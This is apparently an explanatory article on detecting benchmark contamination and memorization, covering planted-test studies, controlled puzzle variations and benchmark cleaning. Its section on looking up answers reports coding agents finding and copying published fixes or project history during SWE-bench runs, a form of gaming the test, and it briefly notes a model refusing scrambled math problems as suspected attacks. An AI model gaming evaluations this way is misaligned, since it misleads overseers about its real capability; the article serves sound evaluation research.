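OpenAI's first hint of contamination was GPT-5.2's success on the 31 nearly impossible SWE-bench Verified items. The tests for one item, taken from the website-building toolkit Django, require a setting named exactly `edit_only`, which the item's description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that such a setting may have been introduced around Django 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1, and the model included it in its answer.

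Reviewers look for this signal by listing the details that the tests require but the description omits, then checking which models supply them. Supplying such a detail is stronger evidence about the score than reciting a fix, because a model that doesn't know the detail should fail. False alarms occur when a model could have guessed the detail or when a reviewer is too quick to call an item impossible. A lucky guess is unlikely when the model's reasoning mentions a later version of the software, as it did here.

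If memory explains all 31 passes, it accounts for up to 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score of about 80%. The effect on the whole benchmark could be larger, since memory may also have helped with items that were possible but hard.

### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

A tester can estimate the effect on the score more directly by dating each item and comparing a model's pass rates on items from before and after its training ended. Suppose a model passes 80% of the older items and 60% of the newer ones. It may have memorized some of the older items, or the newer ones may be harder. Testing an earlier model, whose training ended before either group appeared, can help distinguish these explanations. If it passes 50% of the older items and 48% of the newer ones, the two groups are about equally hard, and memorization is the most likely reason for most of the first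 model's 20-point drop.

The comparison misses contamination if the "new" items are reworked old problems, and exam writers often reuse problems this way. It also depends on knowing when training ended. Anthropic says the public web data used to train Claude Opus 4.6 runs through May 2025, but it also used private data from other sources. The 2025 AIME mathematics exam took place that February, so its questions don't count as new for this model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on them, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the score.

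### Planting test items in training

The cleanest way to measure how exposure to a benchmark affects scores is to expose models to it deliberately. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained dozens of small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark into their training text. The MATH test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The team trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

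Models trained on up to 10 copies of the problems scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers. Scores fell to almost zero in both cases, so the models had memorized the text and learned no mathematics that carried over.

Nearly every model with a single copy of the test in its training data predicted the test's text better than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could achieve, but its score on the problems barely changed. A likelihood test could therefore correctly detect contamination in a model whose score is still fair.

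Memorized solutions were also fragile. The main tests were run at a temperature of zero, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut the scores of models trained on many copies by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, because one wrong word can disrupt a model's recall of a memorized text, and a longer text has more places for an error to occur. Extra training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies.

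Schaeffer and colleagues also trained the models further on MATH's official practice problems, which have the same format as the test. Models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test became better at predicting its solutions, while those that had seen more became worse. The heavily exposed models still improved at predicting new problems of the same kind, but they lost some of their memory of the test. Training on a test's format can therefore teach a model something generally useful while overwriting answers it had memorized.

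These thresholds don't carry over to frontier models. The largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test make up 140 million, or 2%, of them. No benchmark makes up 2% of the text that a company collects from the web. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a frontier model may need far fewer. More importantly, these small models could hardly solve any MATH problems on their own, so memory could add almost 100 points to their scores, while it can add at most 5 to the score of a model that already solves 95% of a benchmark.

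Singh used larger models and compared two versions of the same model on each task. LeakScale has 2,048 database and programming tasks, each with a unique key and four possible values. Only one value makes the program work, and nothing in the task reveals which. Singh divided the tasks into halves and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model, on the correct values for each half. For each task, one version of the model had therefore seen the answer and the other hadn't, but both had the same amount of training.

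| Model and type of task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, databases | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, databases | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

Every gain is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the gains are small for models trained on each answer 64 times. This is another sign that training on an answer doesn't guarantee a model will use it. The larger model gained more on one kind of task and less on the other, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a contaminated score.

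When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gains hardly changed, and when Singh restructured them, the gains were still 2.8 to 5.6 points. These results differ from the collapse on reworded MATH problems because the leaks were different. The MATH models had memorized long solutions, while Singh's models had learned to link a key with a value, and the reworded tasks still contained that key. Rewording an item removes the help that comes from familiar text, but a model that has learned a fact behind the answer can still use it.

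LeakScale's model sizes are closer to current practice, but its tasks are impossible to solve by skill. It shows that leaked answers can raise scores even after rewording. No one has measured how much they raise a strong model's score on problems it could mostly solve anyway, and 3 to 11 points would be a poor estimate.

### Looking up answers during the test

The reference fix for a SWE-bench item is usually on the web, and until testers noticed, it was often in the test environment too. A project's version history records every change to its code, and some SWE-Bench Pro environments contained the history from after the bug report, including the fix, which a model could read and copy. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had done this.

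The clearest way to measure the effect is to run the same model with and without access to the answer. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed the later history from the SWE-Bench Pro environments and left the code unchanged. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, removed the history and blocked almost all web access. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer.

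| Model | Score with access | Score without access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | Jain |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | Gupta and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | Gupta and colleagues |

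The problem extends beyond SWE-Bench Pro to SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 items in several programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes the same test on this set with eight models. None scored higher after the later history was removed, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost the most, at 8.0 points.

How often a model looks for the answer depends heavily on its instructions, so a copying rate applies to a model under a particular harness. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project's history, it scored 66.8%, compared with 49.7% when the later history was removed. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in their study but less than 1 point in Jain's, even though Jain also blocked web access. Gupta and colleagues' harness urged Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, which may have led them to search the history. Jain also found that attempts to find the fix were more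 common when the prompt told a model to keep working without stopping.

Copying was much more common than the drop in score suggests. Jain had a model review the transcripts of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs, and it classified 63% of the passes as coming from finding the fix, which is about 55 percentage points of the 87.1% score. But blocking access to the history and the web lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those items without finding the fix. The 14-point drop may slightly overstate the effect of copying, because blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer would normally use.

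In 2026, Anthropic found that a few of Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, came from unintended solutions. Correcting for them lowered the model's multi-agent score slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A benchmark score that depends on finding published fixes will overstate how well a model does on the bugs users bring to it, because most of those bugs have no published fix. Looking things up can still be legitimate. A programmer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug should use the fix, and some benchmarks are designed to measure how well a model uses all the resources available to it.

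### Reading the transcripts

In Jain's audit, the model that read the transcripts was given the problem and every step of the run, but not whether the run had passed, so the result couldn't bias its verdict. In 57% of the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 found the finished fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. One run led to a web page that contained the hidden tests and the reference fix.

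Transcripts can also show what set off the search. One item concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a small program. The model tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The model concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

An auditor needs a rule for what counts as a lookup, because programmers routinely read a project's history to find out when a bug first appeared. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans two common commands for reading history and, where a harness can't block them, counts any pass that used them as a failure. This rule is easy to apply, but it fails passes that used the commands for legitimate debugging and misses other ways of reaching the fix. *FrogNano* (2026) has a better standard, which counts a pass as a lookup only if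 the retrieved material dates from after the item's starting point, concerns the same issue and influenced the answer. By that standard, reading older code is legitimate even if it resembles the fix.

Strict standards for identifying lookups produce low counts. Gupta and colleagues counted a lookup only if the model displayed the exact change that contained the fix and then passed. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fix on 4.7% of items, though its score fell by 6.9 points without the later history. The count leaves out cases where the model learned the fix from a neighboring change or a later release. VentureBeat reported that a May 2026 audit by Datacurve found a rate above 12% for the same model. Datacurve makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE and reviewed its own set of runs.

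Removing the opportunity to look up a fix is safer than counting lookups afterwards. In the runs for its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI deletes all project history after the original bug report and allows no network access. Even then, a transcript may not reveal a fix memorized in training, because recalling it takes no visible step, so it was lucky that GPT-5.2 left a note about the Django version.

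The last step is to compare the answer with the reference fix. SWE-bench (2025) described a script on the benchmark's website that strips out comments and looks for submissions in which a high share of answers contain the reference fix word for word. A single match is weak evidence of memorization, since many bugs have an obvious one-line fix. According to a digest titled *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic used a model to assign each of Claude Mythos Preview's answers a probability of memorization between 0 and 1. The model gave weight to copied code and to distinctive comments that matched the original, and it discounted overlap that the problem would force on any competent programmer. These checks would still miss a model that remembers a fix but writes it in its own words. For that case, a tester needs an item whose answer nobody has published.

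## Varying a task that looks solved

The easiest way to get unpublished items is to change ones that the model already passes. The tester works out the new answer and tries the model again. A model that has the skill should pass the new version too. If its score falls, the original pass depended on something other than that skill, and changing one feature at a time can often reveal what. A changed version that keeps the original's logical structure and difficulty is called a controlled variation.

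### The procedure, on a problem about siblings

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is her brother's sister too. Researchers call this the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, and it is a good example because the logic fits in one line.

The tester first confirms that the model passes the original task almost every time. Otherwise, a lower score on a variation might only reflect unreliability that the model already had on the original.

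Next, the tester writes down the problem's logical structure. All the children have the same parents, so each brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters. The answer doesn't depend on N.

Then the tester lists the features that should not matter, such as the girl's name, the two numbers, the order in which the question mentions brothers and sisters, and the exact wording. This list is easy to get wrong. For example, changing the name from Alice to Bob lowers the answer to M, because Bob does not count as a sister.

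The tester changes the name, the numbers and the wording one at a time. If all three change at once and the score falls, nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

Every new version needs its own verified answer, ideally from a person who works from the new text alone. The numbers also matter, because some let a model get the right answer by mistake. For example, a puzzle might ask how many sisters a girl's brother has. If the girl has 3 brothers and 2 sisters, the answer is 3, so a model that merely repeats the number of brothers will pass. If she has 4 brothers and 2 sisters, the answer is still 3, but the same mistake gives 4.

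A tester who writes a task's structure as a short program can generate as many versions as needed, but one bug can then make many answers wrong. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes programs of this kind for olympiad problems. One takes the sides of a triangle, calculates the length of a segment as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and gives m + n as the answer. The published code tries only values of n below 1,000. For BC = 101, CA = 110 and AB = 40, which the program's constraints allow, n is 3,714,081, so the program would mark a correct answer wrong.

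Finally, the tester runs every version, including the original, many times under the same harness and compares the pass rates version by version. An average of 50% could mean that a model passes every version half the time, or that it always passes half of the versions and always fails the rest.

### Results on the Alice problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, varied the problem using four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and several styles of instruction, and ran each combination at least 30 times. GPT-4o averaged 58.9% correct, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. The other conventional models (those that don't reason at length before answering) stayed below 40%, and some never got it right.

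The averages hid large differences between versions of the task. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another, although the two versions were equally hard. In versions with low pass rates, the most common answer was wrong, so asking several times and taking the majority answer would not have helped.

A model could fail this problem because it can't add, misreads the numbers or doesn't understand families. To check, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question. One control asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), another how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and a third how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had almost always failed the original did well on all three, and most of the swings in accuracy disappeared. The third control is especially informative because it needs the same sum as the original.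 These models couldn't reliably recognize that the brother's sisters are all the girls, including Alice.

Reasoning models did better, but some were inconsistent. The researchers tested models on three related but less widely known problems, about friends, a larger family with cousins and aunts, and colleagues. The largest conventional models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, averaged well below 20% across the three, while o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% and varied little between versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8% on the friends problem, and its results still varied widely between versions. A smaller model, a version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME exam but 0.3% on the friends problem.

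Publishing a variation can make it less useful as a test, because later models may train on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the researchers released the Alice problem, and solved it almost perfectly. It did much worse on a closely related problem, still unpublished at the time, that mentions both Alice and Bob. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, and it showed the same pattern. This shows that training on the problem is enough to produce the pattern, though it doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trained on it.

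Nezhurina and colleagues list the small variety of their problems as a limitation. For a reader in late 2026, the age of the models is a bigger limitation, since the newest they tested date from mid-2025. The study is now more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence about current products.

### What each kind of change can show

Changing the numbers is only one option. The table starts from the version with 4 brothers and 2 sisters, where the answer is 3.

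| Change | Example | Right answer | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name and numbers | Maria has 2 brothers and 5 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? | 6 | The model relied on the original text or values |
| Rewording | Four boys and two girls are Alice's siblings. How many sisters does each boy have? | 3 | The model relied on the original phrasing |
| Changed condition | Alice has 4 brothers, and each of them has 2 sisters. How many sisters does Alice have? | 1 | The model used the usual method without checking that it still applied |
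| Trivialized puzzle | Alice has 4 brothers and 2 sisters. How many sisters does Alice have? | 2 | The same, and extra difficulty can't be the reason |
| Altered layout | The original with its words in reverse order and a note explaining this | 3 | The model needs text in its normal form, or can't undo the change |
| Removed premise | Alice has 4 brothers and some sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? | There is no way to know | The model doesn't notice that information is missing |

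Changing a problem's names, numbers or wording gives a controlled variation, provided the new text is as clear as the old. Changing a condition, making a puzzle trivial or removing a premise deliberately alters the problem's logic. Changes of this second kind show whether a model responds to the question as written, and a model can fail them even if it can solve the original problem with any numbers.

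### Recitation

One explanation for failures on changed conditions is recitation, in which the model recognizes a familiar puzzle and answers that puzzle instead of the one it was given. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a benchmark for detecting this. Seventeen people collected simple Chinese problems, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and changed each one slightly so that it needed a different method. The researchers excluded changes that only replaced the numbers, because they considered models good at handling those.

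In one of the 158 text pairs, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours. In the changed version they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

Across five runs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the changed versions. OpenAI's o1 went from 86.1% to 29.9%, and o3-mini at high effort from 86.0% to 24.9%. Scores fell by an average of 52 points across 23 models. Scores on the originals were high partly because the team had picked ones that leading models could solve.

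The models may have assumed that the changed wording was a typing error and answered the original problem, as a helpful tutor might. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. o1's score on the changed problems rose to 41.0%, with no loss on the originals, so typo correction probably explains some of its failures. But the average drop only shrank from 52 points to 47. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and the researchers saw models become too strict, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

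#### The same logic in an unfamiliar description

A model may fail a changed puzzle because it can't do that kind of logic in any form. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) designed a control for this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They started with 97 famous puzzles and made "unpuzzles" by editing each as little as possible to make the answer obvious.

One famous puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all end up the same color, and proving it takes a clever argument about remainders. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving every chameleon maroon.

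Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the famous puzzles but only 62.9% of the unpuzzles. o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79.4% and 17.5%. Some correct answers also showed traces of the famous solution. For example, o1 answered "yes" to the chameleon unpuzzle by adapting the remainder argument, which only rules out purple and yellow as the final color. It never showed how the chameleons could all turn maroon.

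For the control, the researchers rewrote 64 unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to the third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet. If a model fails the chameleons and passes the football fans, its logic is fine and the resemblance to the famous puzzle is the likely culprit. These are the scores on the 64 puzzles:

| Model | Famous puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
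|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models that Malek and colleagues tested this way, including these six, did better in the new setting. This supports the recitation account, but the way the team chose its items exaggerates the effect. The instructions for writing an unpuzzle were to keep it only if large models still got it wrong, while the team kept a rewritten version only if the model that rewrote it got it right. Filters like these would produce a gap even between two equally hard sets of questions. The gap for o3 is also only about three puzzles. A fairer experiment would finalize both sets of questions before running any model on them.

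Reciting memorized answers can't be the only problem, because GPT-4o failed nearly half of these easy puzzles even in a setting that should have been unfamiliar.

#### Linking the failures to memory

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which measured memory separately, provides the most direct evidence for recitation. The study took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday is three days after Friday.

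Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. The pattern reversed for 100 people, who scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. Most people weren't fooled by the altered versions, even though asking how something ordinary is possible hints at a trick.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A general weakness in logic would not produce this pattern, because it would lower both scores.

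All the models ran without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results don't show what these models can do at their best. The drops also varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and usually took the altered riddles literally. None of the studies of recitation covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

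### Typos, padding and rewording

Changes to the surface of a question should matter even less than new numbers, since the right answer stays the same. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a team led by researchers at Meta made such changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. They introduced typos and spacing errors, put stray characters around the question, added irrelevant context such as a persona, and paraphrased the text. For each kind of change, they reported how far a model's score fell on the version where it did worst.

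Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to typos and other word changes, 1.9 to stray characters, 1.6 to added context and 0.4 to paraphrasing. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to word changes, 0.8 to stray characters, 4.8 to added context and 5.7 to paraphrasing. The small Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points to stray characters. These figures overstate the typical effect because they come from the worst of several versions, which scored lowest partly by chance. When typos were the only change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2 points on MMLU.

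Small drops can still decide a comparison. Among six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

The team also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results came from the wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model passes a share p of the versions of a question. The variance in its results then splits into two parts:

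total variance = variance of p between questions + average of p × (1 − p)

The last term is zero when the model passes all versions of a question or fails them all. For example, if the model passes all ten versions of one question and five of the ten versions of another, the values of p are 1 and 0.5. The variance between questions is then 0.0625 and the average of p × (1 − p) is 0.125, so two-thirds of the total variance comes from differences between versions of the same question.

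By this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so a model that passes a question half the time regardless of wording would look just as sensitive to wording as the model in the example. They acknowledge this and treat their figures as upper limits. Running each version repeatedly would separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

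Models can also be sensitive to changes in harder problems, as Štefánik and colleagues show with examples from olympiad mathematics. GPT-5.2's score on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on another fell from 60% to 30% because of typos. Qwen3.5's score fell from 60% to 10% when the same mathematics appeared in a different setting. The researchers selected these examples, and each concerns a single problem, so they don't show how common such drops are.

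Some of the gap may also be luck. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per version. If so, a model with a steady pass rate of 45% would show a gap as large as Gemini's about a quarter of the time.

### When the change makes the task harder

A lower score is a sign of fragility only if the new version is as easy and as clear as the old one, and many aren't. Heavy typos make a text harder for people to read too, and an edit can make a question ambiguous. In the English translation of the RoR-Bench problem about the two cars, the changed version has them traveling "in the opposite directions". That could also describe cars driving toward each other, so calculating a meeting time is defensible. The Chinese original, which the benchmark uses, clearly has them driving apart.

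Unpuzzles largely avoid the problem of added difficulty because their changes make the task easier. For other kinds of change, researchers have tried giving the model a way to undo the change or applying it in measured amounts.

#### Reversible layouts

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed the layout of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, it reversed the order of the words, mixed the text of two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag. For nearly every change, the model received the exact rule for decoding the text. A program confirmed that the rule restores the original, so no information was lost.

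GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting lost 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models did far worse, with average losses of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. A tester who looked only at the score would have reported a weakness in mathematics that the transcripts don't show.

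This design deals with ambiguity, but decoding is still extra work. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the lines ran alternately left to right and right to left, and 65% when the text ran down one column and up the next. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point difference came from the decoding or from having fewer tokens left for the solution, since replies that hit the 32,000-token limit counted as failures. To tell which, a tester can first ask the model only to write out the decoded problem. If it does that correctly but then fails to solve the problem, decoding isn't the obstacle.

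GPT-5.4's small losses are easier to interpret than the open models' large ones. A model that decodes a scrambled problem and still solves it is not relying on how the original problem looked on the page.

#### Measured doses

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) started from the 100 school mathematics problems on which an earlier test, GSM-Symbolic, was based, and applied each kind of change at five strengths. For most of the texts, a program assigned the strength by measuring how much the text had changed. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates, some because their meaning had changed.

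For each kind of change, Golsefid reports a collapse point, the lowest strength at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. For o4-mini, which solved 98% of the originals, the threshold is an accuracy of about 78%. Collapse at the mildest strength shows a weakness in the model, whereas collapse only when the text is badly garbled may just mean that the task has become harder.

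GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the lowest strength when the problems contained irrelevant sentences, and the small phi4-mini collapsed at the second-lowest strength of typos. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed at any strength of paraphrasing, typos, reformatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. All four models collapsed when the prompt contained instructions that contradicted the task, though o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only at the highest strength.

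Romanou and colleagues also varied how much of each change they applied, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos, which could partly be because the text became harder to read. Extra spaces and line breaks did little harm, but extra quotation marks caused sharp drops. Those drops are better evidence of fragility than the ones from typos, since quotation marks around a question hardly make it harder to understand.

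### Removing a premise

A tester can also remove something the solution needs, so that the right response is to say that the task can't be solved. RoR-Bench has 32 text problems with no solution, such as finding the one ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. DeepSeek-R1 recognized fewer than 10% of such problems as unsolvable. Štefánik and colleagues report a similar failure on two olympiad problems, one for Qwen3.5 and one for Qwen3-8B. Each model solved the original problem every time but responded correctly to the unsolvable version only 10% of the time.

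Golsefid tested the four models on several kinds of unanswerable question, and how often they recognized one depended heavily on what made it unanswerable. When essential information was missing, they recognized the problem 92% to 95% of the time. When the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini recognized the problem only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. The weakest model, phi4-mini, recognized the impossible premise 47% of the time.

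The prompt required a final numerical answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged the models from objecting. But the format didn't stop them from pointing out missing information, so it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies to the unanswerable questions, and Golsefid did not check its judgments against human ones.

To make a test of this kind fair, evaluators need to tell the model that it may reply that a question has no answer. They also need to mix in solvable questions that look similar, because otherwise a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score.

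## Checking that a failure belongs to the model

When a model fails a changed question, the change may be at fault, since it can leave the question with two reasonable answers or none. The harness can also cause a failure by cutting a reply short or deleting information the model needs. Several famous limits of language models shrank or disappeared when somebody checked for these problems, though others remained.

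### Clauses that may matter after all

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested models on altered school mathematics problems. In one experiment, they added a clause that contained a number but didn't affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% with these clauses added, and the researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

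Apple never released the questions with the added clauses. For a rerun in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them. Accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected clause mentioned that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which left the question with two possible prices. One that passed described a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a question about a smaller order. On the 117 questions that passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

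The rerun has weaknesses of its own. A model wrote the clauses, so they may differ from Apple's. A second auditor, a Claude Opus model, kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The usual measure of agreement between two judges is κ:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of clauses on which the judges agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two auditors had a κ of 0.32. If that figure describes their decisions to keep or drop a clause, they agreed on about 73% of the clauses, not much more than the roughly 61% expected by chance. But the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so their disagreement doesn't change the result.

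A bigger problem is that both auditors were models. A clause that causes a model to use an extra number may also seem relevant to a model auditing the question, so the audit could have removed fair questions along with ambiguous ones. The kiwi clause seems fair, since few people would leave the small kiwis out of the count. A better audit would give people the questions with the added clauses and keep those that nearly everyone answers correctly.

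The 2024 result is poor evidence about current models. Without access to Apple's questions, nobody can tell how much of GPT-4o's 32-point drop came from ambiguity rather than real mistakes.

### Real mistakes among the faulty questions

Cleaning a benchmark can also show that some failures are real. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned fifteen older benchmarks that most people considered saturated. They gave each question to several models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and dropped questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One dropped question began with ten cow stalls and later mentioned "each of the twenty stalls".

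They call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks". These are the average numbers of errors per model before and after cleaning on five of them:

| Benchmark | Subject | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Reading several passages | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic stories | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
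| Winograd | What a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU | High-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

The last few errors on an old benchmark can come from faulty questions or from real model failures. Most of those on HotpotQA came from faulty questions, but almost all of those on Winograd were real failures. In one Winograd question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. The researchers also found from the remaining errors that several models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

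The method misses wrong answer keys that every model agreed with, because nobody looked at those questions. The models also date from January 2025 or earlier, so the surviving errors are things to retest and are weak evidence about the products of late 2026.

### Puzzles with no solution, or a very long one

Apple researchers started another dispute in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Many readers concluded that the models' reasoning was an illusion. Critics replied that the models had no way to pass some of the tests.

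The objection is correct for River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's tests included such cases, and the grader counted every reply to them as a failure, even a correct statement that the puzzle could not be solved. Those failures are not evidence about the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

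For another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the objection was about the length of the answer. A player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out all of them. Apple limited most of the models to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a model has room for roughly 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Failures at 13 or more disks are therefore meaningless, but accuracy had already collapsed at around 8 to 10 disks, where the answer fits easily.

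Alex Lawsen raised both objections in a reply that listed Claude Opus as an author. He asked models for a short program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves, and they succeeded with 15 disks. Lawsen later said the reply began as a joke and contained errors. Its test also doesn't show that a model can follow the steps itself, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can recall.

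*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reported a better check in July 2025. Models could give the Hanoi moves in small batches, so length was no longer an obstacle, but they still began to fail at around 8 disks. The reported Hanoi limit was therefore partly real. When the River Crossing test used only puzzles that have a solution, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs, so the reported limit there had come mostly from the test.

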